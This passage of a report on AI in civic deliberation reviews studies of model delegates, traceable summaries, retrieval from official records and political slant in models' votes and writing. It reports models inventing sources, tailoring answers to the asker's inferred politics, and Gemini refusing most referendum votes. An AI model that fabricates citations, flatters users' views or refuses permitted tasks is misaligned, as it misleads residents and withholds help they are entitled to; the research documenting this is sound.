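In Vuk and colleagues' experiments, groups with a bot discussed between 8% and 13% more arguments. That is only one or two extra arguments, which could simply be people replying to the bot's three suggestions. In the second experiment, the bot had no significant effect when it posed as an ordinary participant. The bot never made participation more even, and in the second experiment people in most of the groups with a bot felt the discussion was less representative. The experiments covered only one topic, on which many people probably had no firm view.

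### Delegates that argue on people's behalf

At the other extreme, a model can do all the arguing. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built delegates that interview a person and then negotiate for them over how to divide a budget among four priorities. Each of 746 Americans tried three methods and rated them out of 10:

| Method | Average satisfaction |
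|---|---|
| Joining the discussion themselves | 7.6 |
| Sending a delegate | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single model, which decided alone | 6.1 |

Delegates closed 68% of the gap between the single model and taking part in person on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and just over half of it on the ratings in the table. People saw delegates as about as fair as taking part themselves. However, everyone else in the discussion was a model in all three methods, so the ratings don't show how delegates compare with talking to neighbours. When the researchers asked people to imagine that comparison, they were evenly split.

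The more worrying results come from 5,947 discussions in which every delegate represented a simulated person. The researchers measured a delegate's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its client wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If a client wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the match is 80.

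Delegates had more influence when their clients told them to write at length, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Delegates that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, rather than one of four rival models, also had more influence. None of these advantages depends on the merits of the client's case. In a town, residents who knew how to instruct a delegate, or who could pay for a better model, would get more of what they wanted. Anthis and colleagues recommend using delegates to amplify people's input, not replace it.

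Delegates may also make people sound more alike than they are. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where delegates join debates on their own, write opinions, propose statements and rank them. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that delegates wrote from memory averaged 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. Delegates that ran on users' own software produced opinions just as similar as the website's, so one model's habits probably don't fully explain the similarity.

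Users of Habermolt can edit or withdraw anything their delegate has written. Most don't watch the debates, so the site emails them each week about the action a model rates most likely to have misrepresented them. This is a sensible use of people's limited attention, although it relies on one model to detect another's mistakes.

### Steering without writing a word

A model that writes nothing can still influence a debate through what it selects. Suppose ArgumentBot has a list of ten arguments for the bypass and ten against, all written by people, and suggests at random ones that residents haven't made. Residents have already made five from each side, so five are missing from each. But the model fails to recognise three of the residents' arguments for the bypass because they were worded informally. It then counts eight missing arguments for the bypass and five against, so 8/13, or 62%, of its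 suggestions will favour the bypass.

A chatbot that asks every resident about lorries and never about the footpath will probably get more comments about lorries, just as writing suggestions drew people towards the topics they mentioned. The order of statements matters too, since people with little time will read and vote on the first ones they see. Even the strict proposal to leave all object-level reasoning to people would have models counter groupthink and steer discussions away from dead ends. Someone has to decide what counts as a dead end, and a resident with an unpopular objection may disagree with that decision.

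Summaries are the hardest case, because a platform with thousands of comments needs them and a model can't summarise without choosing what to leave out. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that all compression determines what an institution sees and what disappears. A summary made only of direct quotations would follow the rule that people write the arguments, but it could still omit some of those arguments.

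The rule is still worth having for some platforms. It prevents a model from reversing a resident's meaning or finishing a resident's sentence with someone else's argument. It also makes the model's remaining influence easier to measure, because an operator can publish ArgumentBot's list, log its suggestions and count how many favoured each side. This is much simpler than judging the slant of thousands of model-written paragraphs.

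### Tracing a summary back to what people wrote

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a way to make summaries open to challenge. The software would split a summary into clauses of roughly 10 to 25 words or word fragments and score how similar each clause is to each contribution. It would then test the apparent sources by removing them and generating the clause again. If removing the comments about cost doesn't change a clause about cost, those comments probably weren't its source.

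Readers could click on a clause to see the comments behind it. Residents could also start from their own comment and see which clauses it influenced. Only the second route exposes omissions. For example, a resident of the hamlet would find that the comment about the footpath had not influenced any clause.

Zaghouani also suggests measuring coverage, which depends on how well the closest clause matches each group of comments. Here is one way to calculate it for the bypass, with invented scores:

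| Comments about | Share of comments | Original summary | With a sentence on the footpath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries | 75% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cost | 15% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The footpath | 10% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Average, all groups equal | | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Weighting groups by size makes the original summary look nearly as good as the fuller one. The gap is clear when groups are weighted equally, so whoever picks the weights decides how much it matters that a summary leaves out a minority. Zaghouani proposes that organisers and participants agree on limits for these weights before the discussion starts, and also proposes flagging any group that scores below 0.7, whatever the average.

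Participants could challenge three clauses per round, people from under-represented groups could challenge up to two more, and people would have to approve the final text. Small and colleagues suggest showing participants the summary so they can correct it. This proposal goes further because residents would know which parts to check.

Nobody has tested the full scheme. Similarity scores can confuse a comment saying the footpath must stay with one saying it doesn't matter, because the two use similar words. Checking also takes time, and the residents with the most time may not be the ones whose views the summary left out. A town could start more simply by sending each resident the summary sentence closest to their comment and asking whether it represents them. A clerk, not the model, would handle complaints, and the council would publish any unresolved ones next to the summary.

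## Limiting an assistant to official documents

Another safeguard restricts the sources an assistant can use. A town's assistant would answer questions about a bypass using only laws, council minutes, official briefings and the traffic study. An assistant for a citizens' assembly would use the assembly's own recordings and report. The model would still choose what to include and how to word it, but residents should be able to trace every claim to a document they can read.

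### Three ways to build one

Developers can tie a model to official documents in three ways, which differ in how much of the original model they replace.

| Method | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The model learns only from official text | Any slant in the official text or from post-training |
| Further training | An existing model shifts towards the official text | Much of what the model learned before |
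| Retrieval | The model receives official passages with each question | The entire model |

Only training a model from scratch on official documents keeps general internet text out completely, but there is far too little official text to do this. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) counts 40,416 speeches in Italy's Chamber of Deputies between October 2022 and February 2026. If they averaged 1,000 words, they would total about 40 million words, while GPT-3 learned from around 500 billion. A model trained on so little text would probably write badly, and it would still need post-training, which can add its own slant.

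Further training takes a finished model and trains it on chosen texts. When YouCongress still had digital twins, Helm-Burger, a user of the site, suggested that trusted editors upload more of each person's writings and pick the more faithful of two replies. The training would produce a small add-on to the base model, which would still supply the general knowledge and habits, including any slant, that the add-on didn't alter.

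*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* compared further training with retrieval, using Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Further training reproduced the whole group's preferences better than retrieval did, so it can evidently change a model's output more. But the predictions were still more accurate for liberal and highly educated participants, which may be due to the base models or the Brazilian data.

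Retrieval doesn't change the model. It is the most practical choice for a town because the town can add or replace a document without training anything.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a resident asks, "Will the bypass make the high street quieter?"

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
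2. It turns the resident's question into a similar list.
3. It scores each passage by how closely its list matches the question's, and keeps the best matches.
4. It sends the model these passages, the question and the system prompt, which might include "Answer only from the passages provided."
5. The model writes an answer, and the platform shows it with links to the passages.

With invented scores and room for three passages, the search might produce this:

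| Passage | Match | Sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic study: lorries on the high street would fall by 40% | 0.81 | Yes |
| Council briefing: the bypass will bring "a calmer town centre" | 0.78 | Yes |
| Minutes: a shopkeeper doubts it, because most traffic is local | 0.66 | Yes |
| Minutes: a resident objects that the road would cut the footpath to the school | 0.35 | No |

The search has worked properly, since the footpath has nothing to do with noise. But a resident who has never heard of the footpath won't know to ask about it. The search can also favour one side among equally relevant passages. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to control this by reordering the results before the model receives them.

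Bias in the model can affect the last step. The model might repeat the council's phrase about a calmer centre as fact and leave out what the shopkeeper said, or write that the study "found" one thing and the shopkeeper "claimed" another. It can also draw on its training despite the instruction to use only the documents. An operator can test whether the limit works by asking questions that the documents don't answer and checking whether the assistant answers them anyway.

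### Panoramic and the French assembly on the end of life

Make.org built Panoramic with France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body. CESE had organised a citizens' assembly on whether France should change its rules on end-of-life care, including assisted dying. According to CESE's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2024), 184 citizens met for nine three-day sessions and delivered their proposals in April 2023. CESE launched Panoramic a year later, when parliament was considering a bill on the subject, so that the public and members of parliament could explore the assembly's work.

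*Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Enhance Legislative Engagement* (Combaz, Mas and colleagues, 2024) puts the material behind Panoramic at forty hours or more of discussion, with reports averaging over ninety pages. Few people would have gone through it all without Panoramic. Users can pick a theme, click on a suggested question or type their own. The search finds 30 to 50 passages, and the model uses them to write a short answer. The sources appear below the answer, including links to the exact moment in a video.

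Some people asked questions that the assembly's record didn't cover, such as what CESE was or how it had selected the participants, so Make.org added documents that explained this. The team also found that telling the model to rely strictly on the search results helped prevent invented answers. But the team relaxes this rule for some subjects, because general knowledge can help explain technical terms. It would be strict about cancer treatment, for example, and more flexible about a technology conference. Make.org's *AI and Democracy* describes every Panoramic response as derived from verified, public sources. That isn't quite true of an answer that includes general knowledge, and a reader may not be able to tell which sentences have a source.

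David Mas of Make.org told Democracy Technologies that Panoramic did not hallucinate when people asked honest questions, though it sometimes missed things. He gave no error rate. In the same interview, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist on the assembly's governance committee, said the cameras had filmed the plenary sessions, where experts spoke, but as far as she knew nobody had recorded the small groups in which citizens talked among themselves. So although Panoramic was meant to open up the assembly, it had little access to the citizens' own discussions apart from their final report, and it mostly repeated what the experts had said.

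Mas agreed that this was a gap but said people in the small groups usually don't want to be quoted. He suggested recording the discussions and publishing only anonymous summaries. This would bring in the missing arguments, but readers couldn't check the summaries against the recordings, and being able to check sources is the main reason to use official material.

*EU civic engagement*, a study for the European Parliament by Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026), includes Panoramic among 11 detailed cases. They considered generative AI promising for providing information, but warned of bias, invented content and opaque processing. Make.org's *EU Institution recognise Panoramic as leading AI tool* acknowledges that the study also raised the risks of inconsistent answers and lost nuance, but says the company had anticipated and mitigated them.

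### A chatbot as a source of briefings

Mowbray (2024), in *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, describes research at the University of Bath that involved "interviewing" ChatGPT to see whether it could write briefing material for an assembly. ChatGPT was not limited to a fixed set of documents, and its briefings on assisted dying were clear and covered a range of ethical and legal considerations that participants would need.

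But many of the sources it listed did not exist. It also tended to agree with the stance of the prompt, and it wrote a plausible conspiratorial account of 15-minute cities (neighbourhoods where daily needs are within a short walk) when Mowbray asked for one. Its briefings contained no case studies or personal testimony, although people in assemblies often reason by telling stories about their own lives.

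Limiting the chatbot to official documents would help with these problems to different degrees. The platform could easily catch invented sources by rejecting any citation that isn't in its collection. Personal testimony would appear only if the collection contained some, which a set of laws and traffic studies wouldn't. The chatbot would probably still agree with the prompt, since it can select official passages that support the user's view as easily as any others.

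Mowbray tested one chatbot, early in the technology's development, and judged the briefings without giving them to an assembly. Waller, Moats and colleagues used ChatGPT in real workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air, but to draw out questions and generate texts for discussion rather than as a reference work.

### When official records represent parties unequally

Even a complete official record may give a model a better picture of some parties than of others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found signs of this in its simulated Swiss lawmakers.

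The study simulated 138 lawmakers. For each one, a model turned votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023 into a map that linked documents to the policies they contained, the lawmaker's votes and the people each policy would affect. An agent (a model with access to this map) then stood in for the lawmaker on 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

The study checked the agents by having each one judge how well its party's press release on a project represented the lawmaker's view. A model wrote a one-sentence verdict, and software converted it to a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with five reference sentences ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The study then produced a second rating in the same way, using the lawmaker's speeches about that project. If the old records were a good guide to the lawmaker's views, the two ratings would rise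 and fall together.

| Party | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SP) | 0.68 |
| Greens | 0.54 |
| The Liberals (FDP) | 0.43 |
| The Centre (Die Mitte) | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP) | 0.22 |

The agents' ratings account for about 46% of the variation in the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats, but only 5% for the SVP, a right-wing party. An assistant built this way could describe a Social Democrat's likely view of a new project fairly well but an SVP member's very poorly, while sounding equally sure of both.

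The study suggests two explanations. Conservative opinions may be more varied, which would leave more mixed evidence in the record. Or right-leaning politicians may more often describe and evaluate the state of things, while left-leaning ones say what they want done, which is easier to classify as support or opposition. The study can't rule out other causes, such as how well the model's original training text covered each party. If that is the cause, two decades of official records did not remove the base model's slant.

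Neither explanation fits the Centre very well, since it scored below the Liberals and almost as low as the SVP. A party's score could also be low because nearly all its lawmakers agree with its press releases. Their ratings would then hardly vary, and the correlation can be low even when the agents are right. A model produced both sets of ratings, so the real lawmakers might dispute either. The differences between parties are still large enough that an operator should check an assistant's accuracy separately for each party, ideally by asking the parties themselves.

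### The case for official text

Supporters of the limit can point to three advantages. Official documents are public, so both sides of the bypass debate can read the same pages. Anyone can check an assistant's answer about the traffic study against the study itself. Someone is also accountable for the documents. If the study is wrong, residents know who commissioned it and can demand a correction, whereas nobody is accountable for an error that a model learned from millions of web pages.

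These are good reasons to trust that a quotation is real, but they don't make the collection of documents neutral. An answer that reports its sources accurately also repeats their bias. For example, a council that wants a bypass may never ask its consultants whether better buses would do the same job. Researchers have had models vote based on official referendum booklets, but the people who write those booklets also decide what to put first.

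Official records also leave out many critics. A parliament's transcripts cover the people who won seats, and mainly those who like to speak. Thirteen of Italy's 400 deputies did not speak in a plenary debate during the period that Tritella and colleagues covered. A town's minutes record the residents who were free to attend the meeting.

Official documents also go out of date. By the time Panoramic opened, the French government had drafted a bill that differed from the proposals in the assembly's report. According to Landemore, the bill avoided the term "assisted suicide" and didn't follow the recommendations on minors. Past records are also a poor guide to sudden shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the Credit Suisse crisis of 2023, according to the Swiss study.

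Outdated documents are the easiest of these problems to reduce. An operator can label every passage with its date and add new documents as they appear. ParliamentRAG, the system that Tritella and colleagues built for the Italian Chamber of Deputies, gives recent activity more weight when it is used to identify experts on a subject. It also excludes what deputies did before they joined their current party group.

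### Adding opponents' documents

A town could respond to the other two objections by widening the collection to include, for example, the residents' association's report and the opposition councillors' leaflets. These would not all be official, but they would be public and have named authors. Make.org did something similar for the 2025 German election, when it used Panoramic to answer questions about the parties' platforms.

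However, balanced sources don't guarantee a balanced answer. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, collected 1,907 questions about American political news, each with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. They broke the content into about 71,400 facts and labelled about 5,200 as slanted. A slanted fact appeared in only one side's account and could sway readers, but it wasn't necessarily false. Models were then given all three articles for each question and asked to answer it.

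In tests of eight Qwen and Llama models, the answers repeated between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts, depending on the model and the side. Newer and larger models did no better, though the study didn't include the leading models of 2026. Telling a model to be neutral mostly led it to include fewer facts in its answers. In one Qwen model's answers, the slanted share of the facts fell from 10% to about 7%, but coverage of the neutral facts also fell, from 54% to 43%.

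The evidence that models favour one side's slant is much weaker. In the main test, four models all repeated a larger share of the right's slanted facts than of the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but none of the gaps was statistically significant. People also agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted. The safer conclusion is that a model passes on much of the slant in its sources, even when it can compare them with other accounts.

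ParliamentRAG handles this by having the model write a separate section for each of the ten party groups. It first searches for relevant speeches, bills and the deputies who signed those bills. If the search finds nothing from a group, the answer includes a note about it, so readers can at least see the omission.

Tritella and colleagues compared ParliamentRAG with Google's NotebookLM on 15 topics, such as justice reform. On average, ParliamentRAG quoted at least one speaker from 97% of the groups. NotebookLM, which had only written instructions to cover them all, reached 95%. The small difference suggests that a good instruction can achieve much of the same coverage, but NotebookLM had an easier task because the researchers had already picked about 300 passages for each topic, half of them relevant. Six experts found the two systems about equally satisfying overall. They tended to prefer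 ParliamentRAG's sources and NotebookLM's prose, but no difference was statistically significant.

### Showing the quoted passage

Residents can check an answer more easily if it quotes the documents. Because a model can misquote, ParliamentRAG has it insert a placeholder giving the passage's position in the transcript, and ordinary software replaces the placeholder with the exact text. All of ParliamentRAG's quotations matched the record, compared with 95% of NotebookLM's. This method is probably the most useful part of the design for a town, since one invented quotation attributed to a councillor could discredit the whole assistant.

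An exact quotation can still give a misleading picture of a group. ParliamentRAG picks one main speaker for each group, using a score for expertise on the topic. Committee membership and past speeches each make up 25% of the score, bills 20%, profession 15%, education 10% and institutional office 5%. The researchers chose these weights by judgement. A deputy who disagrees with the group but sits on no relevant committee is unlikely to be chosen as its main speaker. The weights are public, though, so anyone can challenge them, which is harder to do with a preference hidden in a model.

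A platform could also show the passages that the search found but the answer didn't use. In the bypass example, the shopkeeper could then see that the model had received the comment about local traffic and left it out. This wouldn't help the resident who objected about the footpath, because that comment never reached the model.

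## What models' votes reveal about their political slant

A model limited to official documents can still have a slant, so an operator needs to know which way it leans. One test is to give the model real proposals, ask it to vote yes or no, and compare its votes with those of the parties or citizens who voted on them.

Suppose a town's model votes on five old council motions (the votes are invented):

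| Motion | Model | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the bypass | For | For | Against |
| Raise parking charges | For | For | For |
| Open the library on Sundays | For | For | Against |
| Sell the old depot | Against | Against | Against |
| Close the high street to cars | For | Against | Against |

The model agrees with Party A on four motions out of five, or 80%, and with Party B on two, or 40%.

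Votes are easier to compare than written answers, which Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people to rate. Anyone can count matching votes. A researcher can also use every motion from a given period instead of choosing questions.

However, a vote doesn't show any conditions on a model's support. For example, a model might support a bypass only if it includes a footbridge. Voting also forces a model that would normally set out both sides to choose one, so a balanced assistant can look partisan.

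### Motions from three parliaments

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues applied this method to three parliaments in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026). They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the rest often contains arguments for it. The models had to answer "for" or "against", but on Spanish motions they could also abstain, as deputies there can.

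| Parliament | Motions | Parties | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Left-wing parties, such as the Socialist Party and GroenLinks-PvdA | PVV and Forum for Democracy (far right) |
| Norway, 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red, Socialist Left and the Greens | Conservatives and Progress Party |
| Spain, 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party and Vox |

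Eight general-purpose models voted in all three countries, and a Norwegian and a Spanish model voted on their own country's motions. The national models also sided with the left. All of these models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the results are weak evidence about the models that towns would use now.

The researchers also used the votes to place the models on a map of party positions based on a survey of political scientists. In the Netherlands, the models were close to centre-left parties on economic policy. But on a scale from socially liberal to traditional, they scored about 5 to 6, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. This put the models closer to moderate parties such as the Christian Democrats. How researchers summarise the votes can therefore affect how left-wing a model looks.

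A simple count of one-word votes gives a near coin toss the same weight as a firm vote. To measure how certain each vote was, Chen and colleagues took the probabilities a model gave to "for" and "against" and divided the larger by the sum of the two. If a model gives "for" a probability of 0.54 and "against" 0.36, its certainty is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6, only a little above the minimum of 0.5. The GPT models' certainty was nearly always close to 1, while Llama 2 7B was often much less certain.

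Rewording the prompt, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose", changed some of the smaller models' votes but rarely those of the two GPT models. The overall pattern of agreement with parties stayed the same.

### Adding a party's name

Chen and colleagues then attributed each motion to every party in turn, regardless of who had really proposed it, and left the motion itself unchanged. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 520 when the prompt attributes them to a certain party, that party's score is 52 − 60 = −8 percentage points.

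Naming a right-wing party in the prompt usually made models less supportive. The drop was clearest for parties such as the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain, and GPT-4o mini showed the pattern strongly in all three countries. Gains for left-wing parties were smaller and less consistent. Some models reacted to party names in general, for instance Llama 2 7B, which in Spain became more supportive whichever party was named.

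A party's name can be relevant, since a vague call to "reform the asylum rules" means different things from different parties. But a platform's model shouldn't treat a resident's comment about a bypass differently because the resident mentions a party. An operator can test for this by swapping the party names in a sample of comments, and can remove the names before the model summarises the comments.

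### A Swiss questionnaire

Most earlier research on models' politics used questionnaires. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models both answer a questionnaire and vote on real referendums, and the results differed.

The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. It asks about policies such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). Barmettler compared 66 models with 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, using this formula:

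agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

Here is how it works for three questions:

| Question | Model | Party | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 625 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 10,000 |

The squares add up to 10,625, so their mean is about 3,542. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.354, and the agreement is 100 × (1 − 0.354), or about 65.

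Squaring makes one flat contradiction count for more than several mild disagreements. If the party had answered 75, 100 and 75, the answers would have differed by 25, 25 and 75. The total would still be 125, but the agreement would be about 77. The formula may therefore slightly favour centrist parties, whose members tend to give moderate answers. Barmettler repeated the analysis without squaring, and every model's agreement still ran in the same direction from left to right.

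All 66 models clustered narrowly to the left of the parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing SVP. Agreement didn't always fall steadily from left to right, often because a model agreed most with the Green Liberals, who stand between the left and the centre.

### The same models on 48 referendums

Before each federal referendum, Swiss citizens receive an official booklet about the proposal. Barmettler gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or no. The main comparison used only the short summary in German. It covered eight models because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98% of the time.

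On the referendums, the models agreed most with the Centre and the centre-right Liberals. They agreed with the Social Democrats 22 points less than with the Centre, after agreeing with them 4 points more on the questionnaire. Claude, the exception among the eight, agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although a sample of eight could easily miss a moderate link.

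Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate over specific bills with costs. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than other parties, so a model wary of change will agree with them less, even if it is no more right-wing. Seeing arguments for and against each policy can't explain the shift, because the questionnaire included them and the short referendum summaries didn't.

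The two tests also differed in their issues and answer formats. Barmettler argues that offering two answers instead of four couldn't have reversed the order of the parties, but accepts that the format may have affected the results in other ways. The difference in issues is harder to dismiss, since a model may lean left on rents and right on crime.

### Models that vote no to almost everything

Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums (94%) and Mistral Large on 40 (83%). To check whether this reflected a political lean, Barmettler separated proposals where a yes was the progressive answer from those where a yes was the conservative one.

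| Model | No votes on 23 progressive proposals | No votes on 17 conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The two models seem to have been averse to change in general, not to one side's proposals.

A model's tendency to vote the same way regardless of the proposal can look like a political lean when researchers compare its votes with those of parties. Suppose one party recommends a no on 30 of 48 proposals and another on 18. A model that always votes no will agree with the first party 62.5% of the time and with the second 37.5% of the time.

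A tendency to vote yes would cause the same problem in reverse, and models can have this tendency too. In *ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025), models read speeches by members of the European Parliament and predicted how those members had voted. When uncertain, they tended to predict "for". Predicting someone else's vote is different from casting one, but the finding is a reason for caution about the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish results, since parties differ in how often they support motions.

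A town can check whether a model tends to vote yes or no regardless of what is proposed by having it vote on both a proposal and its opposite. If the model votes against building a bypass and also against dropping the plan, its votes are weak evidence of its position on the bypass.

Giving the models more of the booklet changed few votes. They gave the same answer on 81% to 96% of the referendums whether they had the summary, added background or the full text. Grok was a partial exception. Its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text, but it also refused to answer more often.

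GPT-5.4's votes matched the results of 47 of the 48 referendums, and Grok's matched 29. GPT-5.4 may have learned some of the results in training. Among models with known release dates, the match was not significantly worse for referendums held after their release, but there were few such referendums. A town could avoid this problem by testing its model on proposals that nobody has decided yet.

### The same proposal in four languages

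Switzerland publishes the booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The table shows how often, excluding refusals, each model gave the same answer in every language, and how often it voted yes in each language.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
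| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral Large voted no on most proposals in German and yes on most in Romansh. It refused to answer 42% of the time in Romansh, but even if those refusals were counted as no votes, its share of yes votes would be about 48%, nearly three times its share in German.

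The differences didn't follow the real divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, so the models don't seem to have been imitating each language's speakers. Refusal rates also varied in ways that are hard to justify. Gemini refused 98% of the short German summaries but 54% of the Romansh ones, and only 13% when it had the full text. Two people asking the same question in different languages could get opposite answers, or one might get no answer.

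### How the test changes the result

If Barmettler's explanation is right, models should move to the right whenever they vote on concrete proposals with trade-offs. Yet models sided with the left on the parliamentary motions, which were also concrete. This is possibly because a motion often just asks the government to act, and may include little about the cost once its preamble is removed. The countries also differed, and the models tested on referendums were much newer. Running the same models on both sets of proposals would show which of these differences matters.

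Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority asked four chatbots which party various voters should choose. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases. The PVV alone came first in 30%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Yet when models voted on Dutch motions, the PVV was one of the two parties they agreed with least. These results are compatible, because matching a voter to a party is a different task from voting on a motion. But each result on its own might lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether models favour the PVV.

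A model's measured slant also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 divisive survey questions to six models. Without any information about the asker, the models gave answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker identified as a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

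In a follow-up, the models had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity wasn't given, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, but this result suggests that a question from an unidentified asker isn't a neutral baseline. A town should therefore repeat its test with residents who say they support the bypass and others who say they oppose it.

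*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that many of the studies used poor methods, but counters that so many have found a left lean that it must exist. This is persuasive for questionnaires, and Törnberg and Schimmel found the same lean on three of them. But studies that share a method can share its faults. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the prompts or training the models further significantly changed their scores on this popular questionnaire. Training on politically rich texts didn't shift the scores differently from training on neutral ones.

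In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, using five ways of prompting, and found that some positions stayed the same throughout. An operator can reasonably treat a lean this stable as a property of the model, but has to check for it on each issue.

### Do votes predict slant in writing?

Models on deliberation platforms mostly write, edit and summarise, so testing how they vote is useful only if their votes predict how they do this work. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the opinions models state only loosely predict the bias in their edits, and there is little reason to expect votes to predict it better.

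Before Sweden's 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). One of the models was the same version of Mistral Large that had voted no on 83% of the Swiss referendums. When the Swedish prompts didn't specify a side, most of its texts were entirely supportive on 31 proposals, and there was no proposal that most of its texts opposed.

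This doesn't show that Mistral Large prefers the Swedish proposals, because some of the supposedly neutral prompts invited support, such as a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that tests of writing assistance mostly measure whether a model does what the user asks. But an assistant on a platform would also do what users ask, so a model that votes against the bypass may still write an enthusiastic comment for a resident who wants it.

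Bruinsma and colleagues' results for Grok are harder to explain as obedience. The researchers scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to 2 (entirely for it) and averaged the scores.

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

Grok took the more conservative side each time, whereas a model that supported whatever the prompt proposed would have scored high on both. Grok also took the more conservative side on several questions about migration and crime. In the Swiss referendums, another version of Grok voted no to progressive and conservative proposals alike. The countries and versions differ, but the comparison suggests that a test based on votes could miss a slant that appears in writing.

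Despite its lean on these issues, Grok showed no clear party preference. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The scores also depend on labels generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers had not yet finished checking those labels against human judgements.

In one study, summaries showed yet another slant, towards right-leaning content. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) gave 13 open models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise, so a balanced summary would have drawn about 33% of its content from each. Right-leaning content made up 38% to 66%, and was the largest share for ten of the models. Centrist content made up only 4% to 22%.

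These models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and earlier Gemma and Llama models had voted with the left in the parliamentary votes. But a small language model classified the summaries' political leaning, and it may have been poor at recognising centrist text. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* cites another study of news summaries that found a lean towards the Democrats. A town could not use either result to predict how a model will summarise comments about a bypass.

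A better test would give a model the same material in several forms. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about its stance, then wrote a reply and a comment to go with the quoted post. Another model judged which side the two texts took. In a small check by people, it was right about 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

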